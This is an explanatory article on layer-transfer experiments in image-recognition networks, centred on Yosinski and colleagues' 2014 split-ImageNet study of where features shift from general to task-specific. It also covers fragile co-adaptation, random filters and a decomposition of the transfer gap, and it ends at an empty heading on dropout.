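# Layer-transfer experiments and the shift from general to specific features in neural networks

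## Features, layers and transfer learning: the background

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and training on examples determines what each layer computes. In a layer-transfer experiment, a researcher trains a network on one task, copies its lower layers into a second network, trains the rest of that network on another task, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on the second task from the start. If the two accuracies are about equal, the copied layers must compute something useful for both tasks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) ran this experiment layer by layer on a large image-recognition network in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* to find out where its features stop being general and become specific to one task.

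### Layers, weights and features

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by others called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (often max(x, 0), which turns negative sums into zero). The results, called activations, are the input to the second layer, which does the same with different weights, and so on up to the output.

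A feature is whatever an activation responds to. For example, a unit computes a vertical-edge feature if its activation is high where the image contains a vertical edge and low elsewhere. Some researchers use "feature" to refer to a single unit, while others use it for all the activations of a layer together. In transfer learning it usually refers to the whole layer, because researchers copy whole layers.

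Most image networks of the 2010s combine convolutional and fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. It often then pools the result, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every activation in the layer below. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and the softmax function turns the units' values into probabilities.

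Before training, all the weights are random. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. The network processes a batch of labelled images, and a loss function scores its answers, typically by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class. A procedure called backpropagation works out how the loss L would change with each weight w, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

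$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The derivative for a weight in layer 2 depends on the current weights in all the layers above it, and the derivative for a weight in layer 6 depends on what layers 1 to 5 currently feed into it. So all the layers learn jointly, each adjusting to neighbours that are themselves still changing. Nobody assigns edges to layer 1 or dog faces to layer 4. The layers need not settle at the same pace, either: Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, followed individual features through training and saw the lower layers converge within a few epochs (passes through the training images), while the upper ones took 40 to 50. Joint training can also leave neighbouring layers dependent on each other, which turns out to complicate any experiment that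 separates them.

Validation accuracy is the share of images the network labels correctly in a held-out set that was not used to set its weights. Accuracy on the training images is a poor substitute because a network with enough weights can partly memorise them. When Zeiler and Fergus enlarged two layers of their network, its training error fell from 33.1% to 22.0%, but its validation error rose slightly, from 38.4% to 38.8%. These are "top-1" figures, which count only the network's first guess, whereas "top-5" figures accept the right class anywhere among its first five guesses.

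### ImageNet and AlexNet

The images in most of these experiments come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and in particular from the subset behind the annual recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe. The 2012 release has 1,000 classes, from Siamese cats to volcanoes and traffic lights, and 1,281,167 training images. It also has 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, but the organisers never published the test labels, so, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains, researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set. (Yosinski and colleagues call the 50,000 "test images" in a footnote, though their plots show validation accuracy.)

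AlexNet, which takes its name from Alex Krizhevsky, won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, about ten points ahead of the runner-up. That figure came from averaging several networks; a single one had a top-1 error of 40.7%. It has eight layers with weights, about 60 million weights in all:

| Layer | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | convolutional | 96 filters, 11×11 pixels |
| 2 | convolutional | 256 filters, 5×5 |
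| 3 | convolutional | 384 filters, 3×3 |
| 4 | convolutional | 384 filters, 3×3 |
| 5 | convolutional | 256 filters, 3×3 |
| 6 | fully connected | 4,096 units |
| 7 | fully connected | 4,096 units |
| 8 | fully connected, softmax | 1,000 units, one per class |

Yosinski and colleagues used a freely available version of this network. Trained on all 1,000 classes, it had a top-1 error of 42.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. This was slightly worse than the original, a difference they attributed to small differences in training.

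Later networks differ from AlexNet in ways that matter when splitting a network between layers. A residual connection adds the input x of a short block of layers to the block's output f(x), giving x + f(x), so the block needs to learn only a correction to x. Convolutional networks with such connections, called residual networks or ResNets, can have 50 layers or more, far more than AlexNet.

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits its input into a sequence of pieces, such as parts of words or patches of an image. It passes information between them by "attention", a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the pieces. Each of its blocks applies attention and then a small fully connected network, and residual connections add the input of each step to its output.

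### Freezing, fine-tuning and starting again

Suppose someone has trained an eight-layer network to tell animals apart and now wants one that tells vehicles apart. They copy the weights of layers 1 to 3 into a new network of the same shape, re-initialise layers 4 to 8 (set their weights to new random values), and train the new network on vehicle photographs. The animal network is the base network, and the number of copied layers, here three, is the cut point n.

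The transferred layers can be either frozen or fine-tuned during training. If they are frozen, gradient descent changes only layers 4 to 8, and every vehicle image passes through filters trained only on animals. If they are fine-tuned, gradient descent changes all eight layers, so the animal weights are a starting point and may end up quite different. If the frozen version does well, the animal features were good enough for vehicles without any changes. A good result from the fine-tuned version is weaker evidence of this, since training may have changed the features that did not suit vehicles.

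Outside experiments, people reuse layers in this way to get by with less training data, a practice called transfer learning. According to Yosinski and colleagues, the choice between freezing and fine-tuning depends on the size of the new dataset and how many weights are copied. Fine-tuning many weights on few images risks overfitting, where the network fits its training images at the expense of new ones, so practitioners often freeze the copied weights. With more images, fine-tuning usually improves the result. With a very large dataset, there should be little need to copy anything.

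### Similar first layers, task-bound last layers

The filters in the first layer act directly on pixels, so one can print them as small pictures and look at them. In networks trained on natural photographs they mostly fall into two types. Some are patches of colour. Others are striped patches that respond to an edge or grating at a certain angle, and these resemble Gabor functions, waves that fade out with distance from a centre. In the real-valued version that *GaborNet* (2019) uses,

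$$g(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2 + y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(\omega x' + \psi)$$

where x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation by the filter's angle, ω is the frequency of the stripes, ψ shifts them sideways and σ sets how quickly they fade. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are a standard illustration of both types, and Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, found oriented edges, patterns and blobs in the first layer of a related network.

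Yosinski and colleagues start from the observation that the same filters appear on different datasets and under very different training objectives, including some that use no labels. This is so common that when a network lacks these filters, researchers suspect a bug or badly chosen settings.

This regularity holds, with some qualifications. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports an average correlation of 92.61% between first-layer filters and the Gabor functions fitted to them. However, that average covers only the 48 best-fitting filters, and the network had an extra filtering stage that kept other filter types out of that layer. The training objective can also change the mix of filters. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), when an AlexNet was trained on raw colour images using automatically formed groups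 instead of human labels, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, give good reason to doubt that first layers look alike because every visual task needs those filters. For each first layer they measured an "energy profile", the average strength of the filters' response to coarse, medium and fine spatial detail. On three datasets, profiles from networks that differed only in their random starting weights correlated at 0.97 or higher, and profiles from two different architectures at 0.80 to 0.92. The trained profiles bore almost no relation to the random ones before training. But networks trained on random labels, where there is no visual category to learn, ended up with nearly the same profile (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). And when they froze the first layer at its random starting weights, deep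 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did about as well as with a trained first layer.

Their explanation rests on the statistics of image patches. They derived the energy profile mathematically for a simplified linear network, where it depended on how pixel values in the training images vary together, on the learning rate and on the length of training, but not on the labels. The formula also fitted real networks well. An energy profile ignores the exact shape of the filters, so this does not fully explain the Gabor pattern. Still, it shows that first layers can be alike across tasks even when the tasks don't require it, so whether a layer is useful for a second task has to be tested separately.

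It is clearer that the last layer is specific to its task, because each of its units stands for one class. A unit that has learned to signal "Siamese cat" has no obvious use in a network that sorts trucks from buses, and a new task with a different list of classes needs a new last layer in any case.

Features must change from general to specific somewhere between the first layer and the last. Zeiler and Fergus showed roughly how by projecting strong activations back into pixel space to see which parts of an image had caused them. In layer 2 they found corners and combinations of edge and colour, in layer 3 textures such as mesh, in layer 4 more class-specific parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and in layer 5 whole objects in varied poses. These pictures suggest a gradual shift but don't measure it, and a dog-face detector might well be useful for tasks other than recognising dogs.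 Yosinski and colleagues asked whether they could quantify how general or specific a layer is, whether the transition happens suddenly at one layer or spreads over several, and whether it happens near the bottom, middle or top of the network.

### What earlier work had shown

By 2014, researchers already knew that even a network's high layers could be useful for other tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) froze an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fed the activations of its upper layers to simple classifiers. On Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 object photographs, this gave 86.9% accuracy with only 30 training images per class, against 84.3% for the best earlier method. It also beat earlier methods at recognising bird species, naming types of scene, and matching office objects across different cameras. The scene result is the most telling because the network had learned to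 name objects. It reached 40.9% accuracy on 397 kinds of scene, where the previous best was 38.0%.

Zeiler and Fergus kept layers 1 to 7 of their ImageNet-trained network fixed and trained only a new softmax layer. They got 86.5% on Caltech-101, compared with 46.5% for the same network trained on Caltech-101 from random weights. They had first removed from the ImageNet training set the few images that also appeared in Caltech-101, so that the network was not tested on images used to train it. Sermanet and colleagues changed the type of task as well as the labels. They fixed layers 1 to 5 of a classification network and trained new layers on top to predict the corners of a box around the object. This system won the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest.

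None of this located the transition. The nearest thing to a layer-by-layer measurement was a further test by Zeiler and Fergus, who trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on the activations of one layer at a time:

| Layer read | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
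| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

The first layer scores lowest because a linear classifier can only weight the features it receives, so it has to get from edges to object categories in a single step. Edges may still be an excellent basis for training new layers, so the low score doesn't contradict the common belief that the first layer is the most general. The scores also depend on details of the set-up. Donahue and colleagues got at most 77.1% from layer 5 of a similar network on Caltech-101, nine points below the figure in the table, and did not test any lower layer because they thought it unlikely to hold richer information.

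No earlier experiment had rebuilt and retrained the layers above each possible cut and also included a control to measure how much accuracy the network loses from the cut alone when the task stays the same.

### Generality as transfer performance

Yosinski and colleagues define the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which those features can be used for another task B. They train two networks from random weights, baseA on task A and baseB on task B. They then copy the first n layers of baseA, freeze them, add new layers on top and train the new layers on B. If the resulting network is as accurate as baseB on B's validation images, the features at layer n are general with respect to B. If it is less accurate, and the control shows that cutting the network does not account for the whole loss, that is evidence that the features are specific to A. The transfer gap is baseB's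 accuracy minus that of the network with copied layers. If baseB scores 60% and the other network 55%, the gap is five percentage points.

A layer's generality is therefore defined only for a particular pair of tasks. Features that detect fur and whiskers may transfer almost perfectly from one set of mammals to another but poorly from mammals to kitchenware, even though the weights are the same.

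## The 2014 split-ImageNet experiment: what frozen copied layers did

Yosinski and colleagues made their pairs of tasks by dividing ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups. Task A is to classify photographs from one group, and task B is to classify those from the other. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned 500 classes to each group, which gave each task about 645,000 training images.

Random assignment makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has clusters of related classes, and a random split spreads each cluster over both groups. For example, 13 classes belong to the cat family, from tabby cats to cheetahs, so A and B each get six or seven of them on average. A network trained on A learns features for some kinds of cat, and these should help a second network tell the other kinds apart. The random split is therefore an easy test of transfer, and a good result on it doesn't show how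 well the same features would work on a more distant task.

### The networks

The two base networks, baseA and baseB, are both AlexNets. At each cut point n, Yosinski and colleagues then built two more networks from copied layers. For n = 3 these are:

- A3B, the transfer network: layers 1 to 3 come from baseA and stay frozen, while layers 4 to 8 start from random weights and train on task B.
- B3B, the same-task control: the same, except that layers 1 to 3 come from baseB.

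B3B could in principle match baseB, because its frozen layers are copied from baseB, and baseB's original upper layers, which the researchers discarded, work well on top of them. If B3B does worse than baseB, the cause must be splitting the network and retraining its upper layers from scratch, since the task is the same. If A3B does worse than B3B, the additional drop in performance suggests that the change of task also hurts.

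They did this for every n from 1 to 7. There is no n = 8, because B8B would be baseB and A8B would never have trained on B. They also trained versions of both networks in which the copied layers could change (AnB+ and BnB+).

Raising n freezes more layers and leaves fewer new ones to make up for any mismatch. At n = 1, seven new layers can learn whatever features task B needs from baseA's edge and colour filters. At n = 7, the only new layer is the softmax layer, so A7B amounts to a linear classifier on baseA's seventh-layer activations, much like the classifiers that Zeiler and Fergus trained for Caltech-101. Comparing A1B with A7B therefore doesn't separate the effect of how general the features are from the effect of how many layers can adapt to them. Comparing A7B with B7B avoids this problem because each has just one new layer.

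The researchers also ran the experiment in the other direction, copying layers from baseB into networks trained on A. They used four random splits. Because the classes were chosen at random, nothing distinguishes A from B, so they pooled the two directions and labelled all the results AnB or BnB. Four splits with two base networks each gave eight measurements of the baseline.

### Training and what it cost

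Yosinski and colleagues wanted to study transfer on a well-known network rather than get the best accuracy, so they used the AlexNet that came with Caffe, a free software library for neural networks. They released their code and parameter files.

Each training step used a batch of 256 images and a momentum of 0.9, so nine tenths of the previous step carried over into the next. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by a factor of ten every 100,000 steps, and training stopped after 450,000. That is about 115 million images per network, or nearly 180 passes through its half of ImageNet. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) gives the starting rate as 0.1, but the 2014 paper's supplement gives 0.01.

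Yosinski and colleagues trained the networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage overfitting, but they turned it off for frozen weights. Otherwise those weights would have shrunk throughout training even though gradient descent wasn't updating them.

Training one network took about 9.5 days on one graphics processor. A complete set for a single split would include two base networks and 56 transfer networks, one for each combination of seven cut points, two sources of copied layers, frozen or fine-tuned copies, and two directions. Training all 58 would take about a year and a half of processor time, and four complete sets would take about six years. So there were only a few data points per layer at the time of publication.

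Yosinski et al. partly addressed concerns about noise. Each network's new layers had started from different random weights, yet the fine-tuned transfer networks with n = 5, 6 and 7 reached almost identical accuracy. They inferred that several runs at the same n would also agree. That inference is reasonable for the fine-tuned networks but harder to apply to the frozen ones, whose accuracy changes with n.

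### Frozen layers between similar tasks

The base networks averaged 62.5% top-1 accuracy on their 500 classes. The same architecture reached only 57.5% on all 1,000 classes, with twice as many training images. A network choosing among 500 classes has only half as many ways to be wrong, and this evidently outweighed any extra overfitting from having less data. The networks with copied layers should therefore be compared with the 62.5% baseline.

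Yosinski and colleagues plotted the accuracy at each cut point and mostly described it in words. They gave a number only for the transfer network at n = 7:

| Cut point n | New layers | AnB: frozen layers from the other task | BnB: frozen layers from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | almost no loss | no loss |
| 2 | 6 | almost no loss | no loss |
| 3 | 5 | slight loss | some loss |
| 4 | 4 | clear loss | among the largest losses |
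| 5 | 3 | clear loss | among the largest losses |
| 6 | 2 | clear loss | nearly recovered |
| 7 | 1 | about 8 percentage points lost | nearly recovered |

Layers 1 and 2 are general for this pair of tasks. Most researchers would have expected this for layer 1. It was less obvious for layer 2, although it is consistent with the simple features that Zeiler and Fergus had seen there.

From layer 3 upwards the control changes how one reads the results. Someone who had trained only the transfer networks would see accuracy start to fall at layer 3 and drop clearly at layer 4, and would probably conclude that features become specific in the middle of the network. But the control networks also lose accuracy there, and their task never changed. Writing a(·) for accuracy on task B, the transfer gap splits into two parts:

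$$a(\text{baseB}) - a(AnB) = \big[a(\text{baseB}) - a(BnB)\big] + \big[a(BnB) - a(AnB)\big]$$

The transfer network loses accuracy for two reasons. The first is the cutting and retraining, which also affects the control, whose frozen layers come from the same task. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this loss to fragile co-adaptation, a dependence between neighbouring layers that the new upper layers fail to relearn. The second is that the transfer network's frozen layers come from the other task. At layers 3, 4 and 5, cutting and retraining causes most of the loss. At layers 6 and 7, the control has almost recovered but the transfer network has not, so the change of task causes most of it. On this reading, features become more specific with depth, but specificity is the main cause of lost accuracy only near the top.

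The equation is true by definition, but the interpretation assumes that cutting the network lowers accuracy about as much in AnB as in BnB. This isn't guaranteed, because the new layers in the two networks receive different features. The assumption matters most at layers 4 and 5, where the first bracket is large. At layer 7 the control loses so little accuracy that almost any reasonable correction would leave the conclusion unchanged.

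The seventh-layer features are specific only to a degree, since they still carry over well between two random halves of ImageNet. A7B scores about 54.5%, down 8 points from 62.5%, with seven layers that never trained on any of its 500 classes and a single new layer on top. Random guessing would score 0.2%.

Chance in the choice of validation images is too small to explain the main results. Each task has about 25,000 validation images, so the standard error of one network's accuracy near 62.5% is

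$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{25{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. Variation between class splits and between random starting weights comes on top of that. An 8-point loss is safe from both, but one should be more careful with the slight drop at layer 3, where the researchers had only a few networks to go on.

### From man-made things to natural ones

The transfer gap should grow when the tasks have less in common. To test this, Yosinski and colleagues made a second kind of split, with man-made things in A and natural things in B.

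They found it through WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of concepts and supplies ImageNet's classes. For every concept, they counted how many of the 1,000 classes fall under it. The largest concepts are too broad to split the classes: "entity" covers all 1,000, "physical entity" 997, "object" 958 and "whole" 949. The next largest are "artifact" with 522 classes and "organism" with 410, and no class falls under both. Nearly all the concepts after these sit inside one of the two, such as "animal", which has 398 classes and is part of "organism". "Artifact" and "organism" were therefore the only pair of large, non-overlapping groups in the hierarchy.

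That left 68 classes under neither concept. The researchers looked at example images and sorted these classes by hand, 29 as man-made and 39 as natural, which brought the totals to 551 man-made and 449 natural classes. Most of the 68 are food. They counted pizza, guacamole and mashed potato as man-made, and strawberries, broccoli and spaghetti squash as natural, along with volcanoes and coral reefs. Some of these choices are debatable, but they affect fewer than 7% of the classes, so they are unlikely to have produced the result.

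The networks trained on natural classes were more accurate than those trained on man-made ones. This may be because they had about 100 fewer classes, or because the task is easier, or both. To allow for the difference, Yosinski and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline and then averaged the two directions of transfer. The loss grew faster with the number of frozen layers than it did for the random splits, and with seven frozen layers it was about 25 percentage points, compared with 8.

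This is good evidence that task distance matters, especially for high layers, but weaker evidence about where specificity begins. The plots that Yosinski and colleagues published for this split include base and transfer networks but no same-task controls, so, unlike with the random splits, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss at each layer came from the change of task. If the control at n = 7 would again have lost almost nothing, nearly all of the 25-point loss there reflects the change of task. At n = 4 or 5, some unknown part of the loss would have occurred without any change of task.

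There is also only one such split, while the main experiment could draw new random ones. The two halves differ in meaning, which does not necessarily match how different they look. The natural half is mostly animals, including 118 dog breeds, so classifying it requires many fine distinctions of fur and face that a network is unlikely to learn from tools and vehicles. A split into two equally distant groups with coarser classes might have given a different number.

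*Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) provides some outside support. It covers 15 visual tasks, including scene recognition, telling bird species apart and finding other photographs of the same building. It also found a correlation between how well a layer's features worked and how far the new task was from the original one.

### Layers that never trained at all

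To test whether the frozen features learned from man-made classes were still useful despite the 25-point loss, Yosinski and colleagues also trained networks whose first n layers kept their random starting weights. Accuracy fell quickly at n = 1 and n = 2, and was close to chance from n = 3 on. Even features trained on a distant task were much better than random ones.

This contradicted what many people would have expected from earlier work. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yann LeCun had reported that random filters could do almost as well as learned ones on Caltech-101. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, give results for a network with two convolutional stages and a trained classifier on top. The columns differ in what follows each set of filters. Rectification here means taking the absolute value,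 and normalisation adjusts each activation to the average and spread of its neighbours:

| Filters | Rectification, normalisation, average pooling | Rectification, average pooling | Normalisation, max pooling | Average pooling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, left untrained | 62.9% | 33.7% | 37.6% | 8.8% |
| Random start, then trained with labels | 64.7% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 29.7% |
| Learned without labels | 63.7% | 46.7% | 56.0% | 9.1% |
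| Learned without labels, then trained with labels | 65.5% | 60.5% | 61.0% | 32.0% |

When the design combined rectification, normalisation and average pooling, filters trained with labels scored less than two points higher than random ones. Removing any one of these widened the gap to at least 20 points, so the good performance of random filters depended on this particular design.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, worked out why random filters can be useful at all. They analysed a unit that applies a filter f at every position in an N×N patch of the image, squares the results and adds them up. Among all patches of equal strength, they asked which one produces the highest activation. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, the answer is a pattern of plain stripes:

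$$x[m, s] = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{N} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi m v}{N} + \frac{2\pi s h}{N} + \varphi\right)$$

Here m and s are the pixel's row and column, and v and h are the vertical and horizontal frequencies that are strongest in f. The phase φ can take any value, so shifting the stripes sideways makes no difference. Stripes are still close to the best input for ordinary filters, which do not wrap around. Even a random filter has a strongest frequency, so after pooling it roughly detects stripes of one width and direction wherever they appear, much as a learned Gabor-like filter does.

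Training still improved every design that Saxe and colleagues tried. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, their best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy and their best random one reached 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than a random network with a better choice of filter size and pooling.

Several differences could explain why random layers failed in the 2014 experiment. Yosinski and colleagues note that their network had more layers, different layer sizes and a different nonlinearity, max(x, 0), while the 2009 networks had at most two random layers. Like the 2009 networks, theirs had pooling and normalisation at layers 1 and 2. AlexNet has neither at layer 3. The argument of Saxe and colleagues covers one stage of filtering and pooling, so it gives no reason to expect random weights to work at that layer.

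The near-chance results have another weakness. With three random layers, the training loss failed to converge, so the network did not learn its training images. Its score therefore reflects a failure of training as well as the quality of random features, and Yosinski and colleagues say that other settings might do much better. The quick fall at layers 1 and 2 is more informative, and it contrasts with the good results that Chowers and Weiss later got from random first layers on CIFAR-10.

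The amount of data may also matter. Caltech-101 experiments typically use 30 training images per class. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016; written in 2011) tied the strong performance of random filters to datasets with very few labelled images. Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the fully trained networks may have overfitted on Caltech-101, which would make random filters look good by comparison.

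They checked half of this idea by measuring how much their own network overfitted on ImageNet. Keeping all 1,000 classes, they limited the number of training images per class and trained a network on each reduced set, with a shorter schedule that took about four days per run:

| Maximum images per class | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,300 (all of ImageNet) | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% |
| 750 | 51.5% |
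| 500 | 47.6% |
| 250 | 38.4% |
| 5 to 100 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

(A caption in the supplement puts the last two at 4.4% and 3.8%, ten times the tabulated values.)

Going from 1,000 to 1,300 images per class added only 1.1 points. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that much more data would bring little improvement, so overfitting on the full set was mild. This supports their account of ImageNet but does little to test their account of Caltech-101. Between 5 and 100 images per class, a range that includes 30, the networks converged poorly and stayed at chance level. Yosinski and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would have compared random and trained filters in the same network while varying the amount of data.

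### The reach of the design, and the reviews

The clearest strength of the 2014 experiment is that it varies one thing at a time. In the random splits, the base and target tasks have equal numbers of classes and nearly equal numbers of images, and all the networks share one architecture, so neither dataset size nor architecture can explain a difference between AnB and BnB.

The experiment covers a narrow range of conditions. All the results come from one eight-layer network and one collection of photographs. Most classes in the target task have over 1,000 training images, far more than in many practical uses of transfer learning. In medical imaging, for example, Plested and Gedeon note that a network trained on ImageNet may have to learn a new task from a few hundred images. They call the 2014 study "extremely thorough", but object that later researchers used its findings and settings as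 a template for many kinds of datasets, although it had tested only large, closely related ones.

With little target data, the balance between the two parts of the transfer gap could change in either direction. New layers would have fewer examples for relearning what was lost at the cut, so a same-task control might lose more accuracy. But baseB would also overfit more, which would lower the reference and make frozen features look better. The 2014 results don't show which way the balance would change, because Yosinski and colleagues never varied the size of the target dataset in their transfer runs.

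The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then called NIPS) published three favourable reviews with the paper, and the reviewers asked for few changes. One found the work "a bit empirical" because it relied on manual decisions such as the choice of split, and wanted a quantitative criterion relating the two causes of lost accuracy to final performance. Another wrote that the paper had little mathematical novelty, which was not its aim, and that it gave clean numerical answers to questions many practitioners had. The third liked its thoroughness. No reviewer asked for a same-task control on the man-made/natural split.

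In their reply, Yosinski and colleagues explained how they had used WordNet to arrive at that split. They admitted that they had needed to use judgement for the leftover classes ("Are cooked squash natural or man-made?") and promised to add the explanation, which is now in the supplement. They said they had discussed how to provide a quantitative criterion but did not understand the request well enough, and asked the reviewer to elaborate. The published paper contains no such criterion.

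They also promised, without being asked, to add more repeats of as many experiments as their computers allowed, but the final version still has few data points per layer. One reviewer had welcomed the plan to release the code because other researchers could use it to test whether the results held for other architectures.

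## What the same-task control shows about co-adaptation

The same-task control (BnB) lost accuracy at the middle cut points, which Yosinski and colleagues attributed to fragile co-adaptation. The loss surprised them. As far as they knew, nobody had previously reported that training could be harder in the middle of a network than near its top or bottom.

None of the three NIPS reviewers questioned this explanation. (One got the order wrong, writing that joint training leads to co-adaptation "if too many layers are kept frozen". The dependence forms while the base network trains, and freezing only makes it harder to restore.) But the control measures accuracy and does not directly measure how layers depend on each other, so co-adaptation has to be inferred from the accuracy results.

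### From lost accuracy to co-adaptation

Take B4B, the control at n = 4. The argument runs as follows:

1. B4B and baseB have the same task, so specificity can't explain the loss.
2. The frozen layers are good enough, because at least one good set of upper layers exists for them: baseB's original layers 5 to 8.
3. Training from new random weights ended with a worse set.
4. The first time round, gradient descent did find a good set, and at that time layers 1 to 4 were learning too.

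Yosinski and colleagues conclude that gradient descent found the good solution only because all the layers trained jointly. The fine-tuned control, BnB+, supports this conclusion because its accuracy stays close to baseB's. Reinitializing the upper layers therefore does little harm as long as the lower layers can adjust to them.

The control's design makes it hard to dispute that the task is the same or that baseB's own upper layers would work. The loss of accuracy is a measurement, though from few runs. The claim that joint training made the difference has the weakest support, because the two training runs also differed in another way. In B4B, the frozen layers had already trained for 450,000 steps on the same images from which the new layers then had to learn.

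Yosinski and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the control's recovery at layers 6 and 7: either there is less co-adaptation near the top, or the new layers have so little to learn that gradient descent can relearn it. At n = 7, the second would be enough by itself. The only new layer is the softmax layer, and with everything beneath it fixed, the training loss is a convex function of its weights. Gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so it should reach about the same training loss from any random start, however strongly layers 7 and 8 had depended on each other. The control therefore detects only the dependence that training fails to rebuild, and a small drop in performance doesn't show that two layers were independent.

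### Splitting the transfer gap

The formula that splits the transfer gap in two is a reconstruction, since Yosinski and colleagues describe the two causes of lost accuracy only in words. For example, take baseB's real accuracy of 62.5%, and suppose that at some cut point the control scored 59.0% and the transfer network 57.5% (both numbers are invented). Then, in percentage points,

$$\underbrace{62.5 - 57.5}_{\text{transfer gap: } 5.0} = \underbrace{(62.5 - 59.0)}_{\text{co-adaptation: } 3.5} + \underbrace{(59.0 - 57.5)}_{\text{specificity: } 1.5}$$

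In this example, specificity accounts for less than a third of the gap.

The labels on the two terms are open to doubt, however. In the control, good upper layers are known to exist, but training failed to find them. No such layers are known for the transfer network, because baseA's upper layers sort images into A's classes. Nobody knows how well the best possible upper layers for B would do on A's features.

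To see why this matters, let S be the number of points by which those best possible layers would fall short of baseB. This is the true cost of using features from A. Training from random weights then ends some distance below the best possible result; call it h_A. In the control, it ends h_B points below baseB. This gives

$$a(\text{baseB}) - a(AnB) = S + h_A$$

$$a(\text{baseB}) - a(BnB) = h_B$$

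and, after subtracting the second line from the first,

$$a(BnB) - a(AnB) = S + (h_A - h_B)$$

So the specificity term equals S only if retraining falls short by the same amount over both sets of frozen layers. In the invented example, h_B is 3.5. If h_A were 2, S would be 3 points, twice the result of the subtraction. If h_A were 5, S would be zero, and A's features would be just as good for B as B's own.

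An error is plausible in either direction. The new layers in AnB have to separate B's classes using features that were not trained for that purpose. This may be harder, which would make h_A larger. But A's layers were never trained on B's training images, so the new layers learn from features that look much the same on training and validation images, which could make h_A smaller.

The claim that co-adaptation outweighs specificity at layers 3 to 5 therefore depends on h_A and h_B being similar, which the experiment can't test.

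### Worse training or worse generalisation

In their abstract, Yosinski and colleagues attribute the control's drop in accuracy to "optimization difficulties". This would mean that the new upper layers fitted the training images less well than baseB's did. However, they plot validation accuracy, which would also fall if the new layers fitted the training images just as well but generalised worse.

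The training loss would show whether B4B performs worse than baseB because of optimisation or generalisation. If the loss were higher in B4B, gradient descent would have failed to find a good fit. If it were equal or lower, B4B would be generalising less well. Yosinski and colleagues don't report the training loss for the control.

New upper layers trained on baseB's finished lower layers could plausibly generalise worse. By the end of training, those lower layers may separate the training images more cleanly than they separate new images, so the new upper layers would learn from cleaner inputs than new images provide. BaseB's own upper layers began learning when the features beneath them were still crude. Nobody has shown that this explains the 2014 result, but validation accuracy doesn't rule it out.

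Training methods can fit the training data equally well and still generalise differently. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images), no weight decay and a constant learning rate. Standard training reached 55.5% test accuracy. Shrink & Perturb, which interrupts training several times to multiply every weight by 0.4 and add a tenth of a new random weight, reached 63.1%. In the example runs they plotted, all the networks got about 100% of the training images right, so the difference in test accuracy did not come from a failure to fit. Networks overfit small datasets like this one more easily than half of ImageNet, though, so the 2014 loss could still be due to optimisation.

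In *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) suggest how joint training could produce the dependence. They divide a network into a feature extractor (the lower layers) and a classifier (the upper layers). At each step, the classifier adapts to the current arrangement of the features, and the extractor adapts to the classifier's current boundaries between classes, however complicated either is. The two can therefore end up fitted to each other in a needlessly complicated way. A new classifier could in principle arrive at the same boundaries, but Sato and colleagues think this is usually unlikely.

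Their account fits both a failure of optimisation and one of generalisation. They emphasise the harm to test performance and illustrate it with two-dimensional toy data in which joint training tangles two classes.

### Dropout, learning rates and normalisation

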